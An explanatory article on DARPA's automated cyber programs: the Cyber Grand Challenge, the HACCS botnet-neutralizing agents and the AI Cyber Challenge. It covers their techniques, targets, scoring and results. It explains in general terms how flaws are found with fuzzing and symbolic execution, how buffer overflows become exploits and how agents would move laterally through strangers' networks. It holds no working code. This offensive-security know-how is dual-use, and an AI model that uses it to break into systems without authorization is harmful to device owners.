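# DARPA's HACCS program between the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge

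## The three programs and the techniques behind them

Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS) was a research program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in August 2017. Its goal was to build software agents that could enter networks infected by a botnet, find the infected devices and disable the malware on them without the owners' help. A botnet is a collection of compromised devices that someone other than their owners controls as a group, and the malicious program that keeps a device in the botnet is called an implant. HACCS came between two public DARPA contests on automated security work, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025.

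DARPA was worried about botnets such as Mirai, which consisted largely of cameras, video recorders and routers. On 21 October 2016 Mirai's operators flooded Dyn, a company that translated website names into network addresses, with junk traffic, and sites such as Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter became hard to reach. In his slides for prospective contractors, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)*, the HACCS program manager, Keromytis (2017), wrote that Mirai "shut down east coast internet" that day. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) describe a more modest attack. They counted 23 attack commands against Dyn over about six hours and could match only 71% of some 107,000 attacking addresses to Mirai, so other machines may have joined in. They also suspect that the attacker was targeting game servers and hit Dyn's other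 customers by accident.

Mirai spread by a simple method. Each infected device scanned the internet for others that accepted remote logins, then tried ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62 to find devices that still had their factory passwords. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together accounted for 41.5% of infections in the botnet's early months. Many of the infected devices had no good way to receive a fix.

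DARPA's 2017 call for proposals, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)*, argues that better security on the Pentagon's own networks does nothing about most infected devices, because they are in "gray space", networks that belong to neither the defender nor the adversary. It describes cleaning up one network at a time as too slow and expensive, and says existing methods of acting directly on infected machines were too imprecise and might break something. DARPA therefore wanted a capability that would work even where owners were unaware of the infection and took no part in removing it. Keromytis placed the question of who had legal authority to use it outside the program's technical scope.

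The agents were to get in through n-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that many machines still have because nobody patched them. HACCS excluded zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers do not know about and so have not patched. Keromytis cited a 2015 Verizon report which found that 99.9% of exploited vulnerabilities had been public for over a year. Mirai fits this plan poorly, since the original version relied on passwords and needed no software flaw. It also closed the login port behind it, which would presumably have shut out a HACCS agent along with rival botnets. But DARPA did list credential reuse among the weaknesses of interest, and in November 2016 a Mirai variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers, which is closer to the case HACCS assumed.

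### The programs in outline

DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The contestants were cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and often repair software flaws without human help. According to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), seven of them played for almost ten hours on custom software that nobody had analyzed before. The game was capture the flag, a standard exercise among hackers. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, written by members of one finalist team, describes the task as defending one's own network services while proving flaws in the services other systems defended.

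DARPA published the HACCS announcement a year later, on 3 August 2017, and planned four years of work from April 2018 on detecting infected networks, entering them and removing implants. Keromytis explicitly linked the program to the contest by listing cyber reasoning systems among three recent technical advances under the heading "Why Now?" DARPA now lists the program as complete.

The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and turned to open-source software. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health joined in March 2024 because of rising attacks on hospitals and other health infrastructure, as its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* explains. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for their language models. In the final, seven systems worked for around 143 hours on real projects written in C and Java, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues,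 2026), a study that draws on the finalists' code and the organizers' database. The organizers had planted most of the flaws, modeling them on previously known (n-day) ones. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company whose system reached the final, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction.

| | Cyber Grand Challenge | HACCS | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target software | Custom network services, supplied as compiled code for a simplified operating system | Whatever runs on internet-connected devices in infected networks | Real open-source projects in C and Java, with source code |
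| Kind of flaw | Synthetic (planted by the organizers) | N-day | Mostly synthetic; real zero-days also count |
| Whose machines the system acts on | Those of the contestants, inside a closed testbed | Those of third parties in gray space | Test computers only |
| Attack as part of the task | Yes, against rivals' services | Yes, to enter a network and move through it | No; a crash on a test copy is enough |
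| Human's role | Builds the system; none during play | Decides on use and sets the rules of operation; the agent then acts alone | Builds the system; none during the scored round |

HACCS is the only one of the three programs whose product would act on strangers' machines. Teams in the two contests lost points for mistakes, but a mistake by a HACCS agent could disable someone's router. It could also disable equipment in a power grid or factory, because Keromytis counted critical infrastructure as part of gray space and left the rules of operation to determine whether an agent could act there.

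### From flaw to installed patch

An invented example helps to show which parts of the work each program tried to automate. Suppose a home camera runs a small program that accepts messages from the network:

```
code = first four bytes of the message, read as a number
if code + 5 == 1000000000:
    copy the rest of the message into a 64-byte buffer
```

The code never checks whether the rest of the message fits into 64 bytes. Discovery means noticing the missing check, and both contests required their systems to do this unaided. HACCS could skip much of this step because the flaws it targeted were already public. However, the public record of a flaw might be only a few sentences of English, and a tool would still have to work out from them where in the code the flaw was.

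The next step is to prove the vulnerability. A message with the right code followed by several hundred bytes overruns the buffer and crashes the camera's program. That would be sufficient proof in the AI Cyber Challenge. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the report of a finalist team, defines a proof of vulnerability as an input that triggers the bug. A crash, an exception or, in some cases, a timeout counted as triggering it.

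An exploit is harder to write. The surplus bytes spill into neighboring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction that the program will run next. An attacker who chooses the bytes well can replace that address and make the camera run the attacker's own instructions. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a system scored when its exploit worked against a rival's running copy, patched or unpatched. HACCS also needed exploits, to deliver its agents, but DARPA required that they leave the device working normally even if the earlier detection step had misidentified it. No contest imposed that condition.

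The obvious patch is one line that rejects messages longer than the buffer. Deleting the whole command would also stop the crash, but the camera would lose a function, so both contests tested whether patched software still did its job. The Cyber Grand Challenge systems had to rewrite compiled code, and the speed of the patched programs also counted. Brumley (2018), head of the company behind the winning system, Mayhem, recalls in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that keeping the version with the bug could be better than using a patch that slowed the program by more than 5%. Patches in the AI Cyber Challenge were changes to source code, in the format that human maintainers use.

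Last, the patch has to reach the cameras. The maker must release it, and every owner, or an automatic update, must install it. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, the patches a system chose took effect inside the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge had systems write patches but left their adoption to maintainers and users. HACCS dealt with machines on which this last step had already failed, and it would not have patched them. DARPA asked for agents that neutralize the implant but did not ask them to patch the flaw, so a cleaned camera could catch the same infection again. When a prospective contractor raised the possibility of agents staying behind to block later bots, Keromytis replied that the rules of operation might allow it for a limited time.

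### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

One way for a machine to find the camera's flaw is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to see which make it misbehave. Fuzzing works badly here because four bytes can hold 2³² (about 4.3 billion) values, and only one of them, 999,999,995, passes the test. At 1,000 random messages a second, a fuzzer has roughly a 2% chance of success after a full day and needs about five weeks to reach an even chance.

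Most modern fuzzers improve on blind guessing by recording which parts of the code each input reaches, keeping any input that reaches something new, and making small changes to it. This helps only if a partly correct guess reaches new code. *Steelix* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that crashes on the word MAZE. If the program checks one letter at a time, each correct letter opens up new code, and the fuzzer needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. If it compares all four letters at once, three correct letters produce the same result as none, and the fuzzer may again need up to 2³² tries. The camera's test is of this second kind.

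Symbolic execution treats the program's input as an unknown and solves for values that make the program reach a chosen point in the code. For the camera, the tool calls the first four bytes *x* and follows the program line by line. At the test, the program performs the copy if *x* + 5 = 1,000,000,000 and skips it otherwise. The tool passes this equation to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, and gets back *x* = 999,999,995. A message that starts with this number reaches the faulty copy on the first try.

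The method works poorly on programs with many branches. Suppose the camera also reads a 40-character device name and treats letters differently from other characters. Each character doubles the number of possible routes through the code, so the name alone creates 2⁴⁰ routes, more than a trillion. Specialists call this path explosion. A fuzzer avoids the problem because it can try many names with little computation and does not have to account for every route.

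Fuzzing and symbolic execution get stuck on different parts of a program. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) describes programs as compartments separated by narrow checks, where fuzzing is suited to exploring a compartment and symbolic execution to getting through the check at its edge. The tool runs a fuzzer until it stops making progress, uses the solver to produce inputs that pass the next check, gives those inputs to the fuzzer, and repeats.

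Mayhem combined the methods for much the same reason. Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence Just Changed the Future of Information Security* (2016) reports that its fuzzer and symbolic executor exchanged interesting test inputs through a shared database. The fuzzer found shallow bugs quickly but failed on complicated conditions, while the symbolic executor could reach deeper code but was too slow to explore everything. Brumley concedes that his team had favored symbolic execution, partly because it was a promising subject for academic papers, and learned during the contest that it was a mistake to look for a single best technique. Often the symbolic executor reached a promising stretch of code and the fuzzer then found the bug there, so it is hard to attribute the discovery to either one.

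These are developers describing their own products, but other teams reached a similar design. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) traces a typical crash from recorded network traffic to the fuzzer, then to symbolic execution, and back to the fuzzer.

### What a language model adds

Neither technique uses information about what the code is for. A programmer who opened the camera's source would see the constant 1,000,000,000 and the unchecked copy within a minute, and might find the message format in the manual. Large language models, which the 2016 teams did not have, can do some of this reading. Given the source, a model can flag the copy as suspicious, propose a message that reaches it and draft the missing length check.

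DARPA wanted a version of the reading step before such models were available. For HACCS, Keromytis suggested applying natural language processing to public descriptions of flaws to point analysis tools at the vulnerable code.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, language models mostly worked alongside the older tools. All seven finalists ran fuzzers, and Zhang and colleagues found that six used models to produce starting inputs for them. A model would read the harness, the short piece of code that feeds inputs to the software under test, and infer what format it expected. Some teams also used a model when a fuzzer had stalled at a check like the camera's. The models wrote short Python scripts to generate the inputs rather than writing them directly. Five teams used models with conventional analysis tools to list likely flaws and discard poor candidates. Repair also took a good share of the effort.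 Kim and colleagues set aside about a quarter of their $50,000 model budget for patching.

A model's prediction of where a flaw lies is easy to check by running the program and seeing whether it crashes. Patches are harder to judge because a patch may stop the crash and pass every available test but break something that no test covers. After the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the organizers had people assess the submitted patches by hand before settling the scores.

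## Program documents: what HACCS planned and what is known of its results

DARPA split HACCS into four technical areas and wanted contractors to start on all of them at once. Three were the successive steps of an operation: finding infected networks, getting an agent into them, and having the agent deal with the implants. The contractor for the remaining area would combine the pieces into one system and test it.

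### How an operation would work

DARPA asked for tools that could find botnets by recognizing two kinds of traffic, the orders infected devices receive from their operator and the attacks they send out, even when the operator disguised it. The tools then had to "fingerprint" each infected network by working out from the outside how many devices it contained, what they were, and what software they ran, including the versions. The version matters because a flaw in one release may be gone from the next.

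Devices are hard to fingerprint when they share a public address. A home router usually gives all the devices behind it a single public address, and some internet providers put many households behind one, so an outside observer may see only their combined traffic. DARPA told bidders to deal with both cases. It also wanted ways to fingerprint devices whose software the contractors could not obtain and study.

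To get in, contractors had to turn public reports of n-day flaws into working exploits. They might start from a database entry or a test that shows whether a device has the flaw. Existing tools were best at memory corruption, as in the camera example, but DARPA also wanted them to handle other flaws, such as those in web applications and those that let users gain privileges they should not have. Keromytis expected difficulties with these other flaws. Many of the affected programs use interpreted languages, which run differently from the compiled code that cyber reasoning systems usually handled. A tool also needs a way to detect that its attack worked, and while memory corruption often causes a crash, a bypassed login may look like any other login.

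DARPA suggested that an agent could reach an infected device through other devices on the same network, or through the cloud services those devices use. This partly solves the problem of malware like Mirai that closes the login port after infecting a device, since the agent could enter through a printer in the same house, for example. DARPA was also interested in flaws in the implants themselves.

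Once inside, the agent would have to move from device to device through a network it knew only partly or not at all, which security specialists call lateral movement. Keromytis suggested that agents might learn this from human operators in military exercises. If an agent could not get onto the infected device, it might still reach a position, such as the router, from which it could block the implant's traffic. Hiding the agent's presence was not a priority.

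The fourth contractor, the integrator, would build the overall system, including the "actual neutralization effects", meaning whatever the agent does to an implant it reaches. It would also act as what DARPA called the "Voice-of-the-Offense", with final responsibility for evaluating the system. To avoid conflicts of interest, DARPA barred the integrator from working on the other three parts. This kept it from evaluating teams it was competing with, although it would still evaluate a system it had assembled itself.

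### Targets and limits

DARPA planned three phases of 16 months each. With a start in April 2018, they would have ended in about August 2019, December 2020 and April 2022. The table gives the targets for each phase.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's internet addresses characterized | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy of botnet detection and fingerprinting | 80% | 90% | 95% |
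| N-day exploits | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Additional classes of vulnerability | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Simulated network layouts | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Rules of operation | No target | Formally specified | Formally verified |
| Integration | Voice-of-the-Offense | Design and build the framework | Demonstrate in a military exercise |

The first row presumably refers to IPv4, the older form of internet address, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. If so, the final target covers about 3.4 billion of them. The newer form, IPv6, has too many possible addresses for anyone to survey 80% of them, although DARPA asked bidders how they would deal with it.

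Contractors would run their own evaluations in each phase, then hand over data and prototypes so that DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory could check the results. At the July 2017 briefing, DARPA had an accuracy figure for Phase 1 but not yet a method for measuring it. When someone asked how the figure would be validated, Keromytis replied that strong proposals would have a convincing plan and that DARPA would try to check against other data.

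The program's limits were mostly about harm to bystanders. DARPA excluded zero-days, limited how long agents could stay, and wanted them to shut down cleanly when they had finished or had found that a network contained no botnet. When asked whether an agent could cut off a network's other communications, Keromytis said he preferred minimal side effects and required contractors to understand and measure any that were unavoidable. This is weaker than a ban, because a contractor could meet the requirement with an agent that sometimes disconnects a household, as long as the contractor had tried to avoid this and could say how often it happens.

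Another questioner asked whether "true cyber defense" required authorizing someone to carry out offensive operations. Keromytis did not answer yes or no, and set aside questions of doctrine and legal authority. The finished technology would go to "operational partners" who already had the legal authority to use it. But the contractors still had to address the subject to some extent, because they had to write rules of operation that a machine could follow, and someone would have to decide what those rules permitted. Keromytis's slides noted that most botnet devices are outside US jurisdiction.

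### What 95% accuracy could mean

DARPA's list of targets does not define accuracy, and what an accuracy target requires depends heavily on the definition. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the program.

Suppose a detector examines a million addresses, each belonging to a different network, and 1,000 of them are infected. The detector correctly classifies 95% of the infected addresses and 95% of the clean ones. It therefore flags 950 infected addresses, but it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only about 2% of its 50,900 flags are correct. An operator who sent an agent to every flagged address would break into about 53 clean networks for each infected one.

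The problem is that clean addresses far outnumber infected ones, and a real botnet can infect an even smaller share of addresses than this. Mirai had about 600,000 devices at its peak. If each had its own IPv4 address, about one address in 7,000 was infected, and about 0.3% of the same detector's flags would be correct across the whole IPv4 internet.

Other definitions of accuracy give very different results. If accuracy means the share of all addresses classified correctly, a detector that never flags anything scores 99.9% in the example, which exceeds the Phase 3 target even though it finds no infected devices. The target is much harder to meet if accuracy means the share of flags that are correct. A detector that found the same 950 infected addresses could then wrongly flag only 50 clean ones, or about one in 20,000.

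Repeated checks could help a great deal. Suppose the operator applies a second test that is also 95% accurate on both kinds of address, and its errors are independent of the first test's. About 900 infected and 2,500 clean addresses remain flagged, so roughly 27% of the flags are now correct. A third such test raises this to about 87%. Independent tests may be hard to find, however, because a clean device that behaves oddly enough to be flagged by one traffic analysis may well be flagged by the next.

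An agent could also check from inside and leave if it found nothing, as DARPA required. That should limit the damage from a false alarm, but by then the agent has already used an exploit on a stranger's network. It may also have used the wrong exploit. If the fingerprint is wrong for one flagged network in 20, about 2,500 of the 50,900 networks in the first example would receive an exploit meant for a different device or version. DARPA's requirement that exploits do no harm to misidentified devices is therefore very important, and it is probably one of the hardest in the program to meet.

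### What verified code can guarantee

DARPA hoped to make the agents safe partly through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A proof can cover every input the program could receive, as long as its assumptions hold, while testing an agent on 10,000 simulated networks shows only how it behaves on those networks.

Suppose that the rules of operation forbid an agent to touch medical equipment, and that a programmer expresses the rule like this:

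```
if device_type == "medical":
    leave the device alone
else if implant_found:
    stop the implant
```

Verification could prove that the agent never tries to stop an implant on a device labeled "medical", but not that the label is correct. If the traffic of a hospital's infusion pump looks like a camera's and the fingerprinting tool labels the pump "camera", the agent can interfere with the pump even though its verified code is running as specified.

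Proofs are more useful for rules that do not require the agent to identify anything. A time limit requires only a working clock, and a limit on the number of devices an agent may enter requires only a counter. These limits matter because an agent that ignored its time limit or spread indefinitely would be a worm. Verification could also rule out ordinary programming errors in the agent, including the kind of memory error it exploited to enter the network.

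The final target of 95% of the agent's code also leaves a gap, because the share of code is a poor measure of risk. The remaining 5% could be the part that acts on other people's devices. The exploit depends on how faulty software on those devices behaves, and a contractor who has never seen that software cannot easily prove anything about it. It is also unclear whether the 95% target covered the neutralization effects, which DARPA assigned to the integrator rather than the teams building the agents.

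### Descent from the Cyber Grand Challenge

In its fiscal 2019 budget request, DARPA described HACCS as "building on technology developed in the Cyber Grand Challenge program" (*Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, 2018). The link to that 2016 contest is clearest in the exploit work, where DARPA wanted to take cyber reasoning systems from the contest's custom programs to complex software on real operating systems. The contest was much less useful for recognizing botnet traffic or moving through an unfamiliar home network.

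The same budget request includes a second successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge, Symbiotic Cyber Operations. It was to combine automated defenses like those from the challenge with tools from Plan X, an older DARPA program for planning and carrying out military cyber operations. Plan X gave human operators graphical displays of network activity and was meant to help them estimate a mission's collateral damage. DARPA imagined fast-moving operations in which computers did the work "under human supervision". For 2019 it planned software that would determine which actions the rules of engagement allowed, rank them by likelihood of success, and decide when a proposed action should go ahead.

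HACCS was also connected to Plan X, which Keromytis named as an existing framework into which the integrator might fit the HACCS components. The two branches were therefore closer in 2017 and 2018 than they appear in later descriptions. Both involved writing down limits on military action for a computer to apply.

A year later, DARPA had renamed Symbiotic Cyber Operations and narrowed it. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), the request for fiscal 2020, lists it as Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS), a program to find software vulnerabilities. The new entry omits the plan for software that reasons about rules of engagement. CHESS systems would instead identify where automated analysis lacked information and present those gaps to people in a form they could understand. DARPA wanted even people with no security experience to be able to contribute.

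HACCS and CHESS thus planned to use people at different stages. A HACCS agent would act alone once inside a network, because nobody could supervise agents in hundreds of thousands of home networks one at a time. People therefore had to build their judgment into the agent's rules beforehand. In CHESS, people would help throughout the analysis, because some kinds of flaw still required human insight and an analyst can spend an afternoon on one puzzling function.

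The AI Cyber Challenge's connection to these programs is less clear. The budget requests and briefings discussed here date from 2017 to 2021, before that contest began, so they cannot show whether its organizers drew on HACCS. CHESS seems closer to the contest than HACCS does. For fiscal 2020, DARPA planned for CHESS to prove that a vulnerability exists, generate a specific patch that does not disrupt the software, and test its methods on synthetic flaws in complex software. But the Cyber Grand Challenge had also asked machines to find, prove and patch planted flaws, so the resemblance does not establish whether the idea for the AI Cyber Challenge came from CHESS or the 2016 contest.

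### Money, contracts and results

At the July 2017 briefing, DARPA declined to disclose the budget for HACCS. In its fiscal 2019 budget request, dated February 2018, it listed $10.7 million for 2018 and asked for $21 million for 2019. A year later it revised those figures to $15.2 million and $19 million, and requested $22.5 million for 2020. The revised figures and the 2020 request total about $57 million over three years, though the 2020 amount was only a request.

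DARPA received 30 offers, according to ExecutiveBiz, a news site on government contracting. It awarded $8.7 million to Systems & Technology Research and $7.5 million to Arizona State University. In April 2018 it added $7.9 million for Kudu Dynamics, $7.3 million for Sotera Defense Solutions and $6.5 million for Aarno Labs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security*. Packet Forensics received a $10 million order, according to the same publication's *Packet Forensics pursues DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security*. DARPA initially committed only $625,000 to Systems & Technology Research and $493,000 to Arizona State, about 7% of each contract, so the award amounts do not show how much it spent.

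The budget requests mostly describe intentions. For 2019, DARPA planned to test agents in synthetic environments and to demonstrate that it could characterize infected networks. For 2020, it planned to evaluate the agents' behavior in "contained environments" and to work out with future users how the technology might fit into their systems. The second request dates from March 2019, about five months before Phase 1 was due to end, which was too early to report whether the program had met its first full set of targets. Keromytis had also wanted tests "in real conditions as opportunities arise", but neither request mentions such tests.

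Peter Highnam, then DARPA's acting director, told reporters in July 2020 that HACCS was making strides in bringing AI into cyber operations, as Munoz (2020) reported for the defense publisher Janes. He also called it one of the agency's flagship efforts. The report gives no figures for accuracy, exploits or verified code, and an agency head is unlikely to dwell on a flagship program's failures when speaking to the press. Highnam's remarks are reasonable evidence that work was continuing in what should have been Phase 2, but they show little about its results.

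The other statement is more informative because it covers both branches. *Supply Chain Dilemmas* (Scherlis, 2021), a set of slides from the director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, lists concrete accomplishments for CHESS. A prototype had helped to find five critical vulnerabilities in Adobe products on more than a billion devices. It had also found 103 vulnerabilities in software for Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript outside a web browser. The slides do not separate what the machines found from what their human partners contributed, so these results show little about full automation. Still, the flaws were in real software, and the finders disclosed them responsibly. The slides include HACCS in an overview of cyber operations but list no accomplishments for it, although by October 2021 it should have been well into its final phase.

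That silence may mean that HACCS fell short of its targets, or that it produced results DARPA did not want to publicize. The agency ran the program at an unclassified level but warned bidders that some contracts would require permission to publish results, particularly those that could reveal the performance of military systems. DARPA would have an obvious reason to keep a working collection of 1,000 exploits for unpatched devices private, whereas a flaw found in Adobe's software would normally be announced once Adobe had fixed it.

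None of these documents gives a measured result for any target in the table. Every contractor had to submit a final technical report, including lessons learned, to DARPA at the end of its contract, and measured results would most likely be there.

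## Contest results: the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge

The two contests are much better documented than HACCS. DARPA released the scores from every round of the Cyber Grand Challenge's 2016 final, and the organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge gave researchers their full database of results.

### The operating system and scoring of the 2016 contest

The programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest and kept incompatible with all other software so that teams could experiment safely. Programs use system calls to ask an operating system to do things such as open a file or send data. Linux has hundreds of system calls, but DECREE had only seven, which let a program send, receive and wait for data, claim and release memory, get random numbers, and stop. Programs could not store files, and Trail of Bits' *Your tool works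 better than mine?* (2016) adds that DECREE had no threads or shared memory. This simplicity helped symbolic execution in particular, because a tool that analyzes a program this way must also model how the operating system responds to it. The team that came third wrote in Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that many of its members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

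Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they designed. In the final, a system's score for one program in one round was a product of three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program lost functions or used noticeably more time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the system's exploit worked on. If a patch kept availability at 0.9 and stopped every attack, and the system's exploit worked on three rivals, multiplying the three values would give a score of 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.7. Patching also reduced availability to zero for one round, while rivals could download and study the patched program.

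An exploit counted as an attack in the final only if it either crashed the program with chosen values in two of the processor's registers, one of which holds the address of the next instruction, or read four bytes from a secret area of memory. An ordinary crash did not count. The organizers intended the two accepted results as stand-ins for taking over a machine and stealing a secret.

### How a good bug finder failed to qualify

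The June 2015 qualifier had no live opponents. Each system had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. To score on a program, a system had to produce a patched version that stopped at least one of the organizers' attacks, and it could double that score by supplying an input that crashed the original.

Trail of Bits found flaws in 65 of the programs, which it says was the second-highest number, and rewrote 94 to remove flaws. It still came ninth, and only seven teams advanced.

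The programs patched by the Trail of Bits system were too slow. The system translated each program into an intermediate code, added a check to every memory access that it could not prove safe, and translated the result back. It could therefore repair flaws it had never found, which explains how it patched more programs than it could crash. But the checks took processor time, and the official median slowdown was 76%. There was no penalty for a slowdown of up to 10%, and a program slowed by 100% or more earned no points. The patches also caused 38 of the 94 programs to lose some or all of their functionality.

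The team did not expect this because DARPA kept its measuring tools secret to stop contestants from gaming them. In Trail of Bits' own tests, the worst patching method slowed programs by 33% and increased memory use by 69%. The team therefore chose to save memory by using more processor time, which was the wrong choice. DARPA had let contestants use the official tools at two practice events, but Trail of Bits' patcher was not fully working until after the second. The team calculated its score as 106, enough for second place, but the official score was 21.36. Price and colleagues concede that the secrecy created too much ambiguity and led some teams to model the performance overhead incorrectly.

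### Mayhem's win and the idle system

Seven systems played 96 rounds in the Cyber Grand Challenge final. Mayhem won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points, ahead of Xandra with 262,036 and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish with 254,452. These totals come from fuzyll's (2016) analysis of DARPA's raw data, *The Only Winning Move*.

Mayhem won despite doing nothing for about the last 30 rounds, which the same analysis attributes to the system taking too long to receive data. The scores fit this account. In every round from 71 to 94, Mayhem earned exactly what fuzyll calculated an idle system, one that never patched or attacked anything, would have earned.

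Over the whole game, the idle system would have earned 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. It would have done so well because the contestants proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 challenges. An unpatched program was usually safe, so patching it often lowered the score for no benefit. The estimate may be somewhat too high, since some exploits that failed against patched rivals might have worked on a system that patched nothing.

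The final was a poor test of patch quality because the organizers had dropped the reference attacks they used in the qualifier. If no contestant could exploit a flaw, nobody tested whether a patch had fixed it. Good technical performance also did not guarantee a good score. Shellphish writes that its system, Mechanical Phish, made more successful exploits than any other and had the fewest of its own programs exploited, but lost points through its strategy.

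Mayhem then played against human teams in that week's DEF CON capture-the-flag contest. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, had told DARPA (2016) that any finish except last place "would be shocking". Mayhem came last of 15 with 72,047 points. The team above it had 73,368 and the winner, PPP, had 113,555. The contest's organizers, LegitBS (2016), noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Brumley, who was also PPP's faculty mentor, recalls that PPP suspected a particular line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second.

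### Real projects with planted flaws

For the AI Cyber Challenge, the organizers planted flaws in real projects such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. Zhang and colleagues count 63 of these flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java, across the final's 48 scored challenges. In the 16 full-scan challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project. In the 32 delta-scan challenges, competing systems received a recent change to the code and had to find flaws it had introduced or exposed. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) limited scoring to flaws that could cause a crash through one of the supplied harnesses.

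Systems could make four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Content | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A repair that preserves the software's functions | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment | A verdict on whether a supplied bug report is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A grouping of submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

An immediate answer earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. Wrong answers also reduced a system's total for the challenge. The reduction was negligible if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% if half were, and 13% if 40% were. These figures match a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. This is quite lenient, since a maintainer would probably lose patience with a system if half its patches were bad. Wrong bundles were riskier because they could score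 below zero.

Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models during the final. For development, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated another $50,000 in model credits per team, or $350,000 per company, and provided technical support. They had given each team smaller amounts for the semifinal. Anthropic's usual limits on how much text a customer could process per minute were too low for systems working on several challenges at once, so the organizers negotiated limits more than four times as high, according to Kim and colleagues. The teams mostly used these three companies' language models. Only Team Atlanta deployed a model it had fine-tuned itself.

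### Counting the flaws and the cost

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the August 2025 final. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides for the award ceremony, program manager Carney counted 70 planted flaws. The contest administrator later reduced the count to 63, and the corrected text of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) uses the new total. The numbers of flaws found and patched did not change.

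| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, original count | Final, corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 70 (77%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 15 of 22 (68%) | 43 of 54 (80%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |

The final's 68% is the share of all planted flaws that the teams patched, although DARPA describes it as the share of identified flaws. The last row gives the share of identified flaws that were patched, which rose much less between the two rounds, so most of the improvement was in finding flaws.

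The semifinal and final also differed. The semifinal used only five projects, and a system earned points for a patch only if that system had also proved the flaw. The final dropped the proof requirement, which may account for some of the increase in patches. All these figures combine the results of different teams. The winning system by itself proved 43 flaws.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18, of which 12 were in Java and six in C. The maintainers had independently found one of the C flaws. The teams patched 11, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patched. They do not explain the difference, though disclosure to maintainers was still under way when DARPA announced its figures.

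The teams spent about $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on language models. Carney put the cost of each success at about $152, counting any of the four kinds of submission. This figure is hard to reproduce. It implies roughly 2,360 successes, but the accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues' study imply only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed, or over $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates or included only part of the spending. Both figures exclude the cost of building the systems, and they don't show the cost of a patch, because judging someone else's bug report also counted as a success.

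### Atlantis, RoboDuck and Buttercup

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits' Buttercup with 219.4 and Theori's RoboDuck with 210.7. Team Atlanta writes that many of its members had worked on Crspy, which finished last in the 2016 final. Trail of Bits was competing again ten years after failing to qualify for that final.

Atlantis combined as many methods as its builders thought useful. It ran several fuzzers in parallel, used symbolic execution, and had language models write inputs and input-generating programs for the fuzzers. Each method could pass promising inputs to the others. For repair, it had eight patching agents with different designs and stopped once one produced a patch that passed its tests. One module, which combined fuzzing with language models and worked on both C and Java, produced 84 of the 118 proofs that passed the contest's automatic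 checks. Kim and colleagues warn that the logs behind these counts are incomplete.

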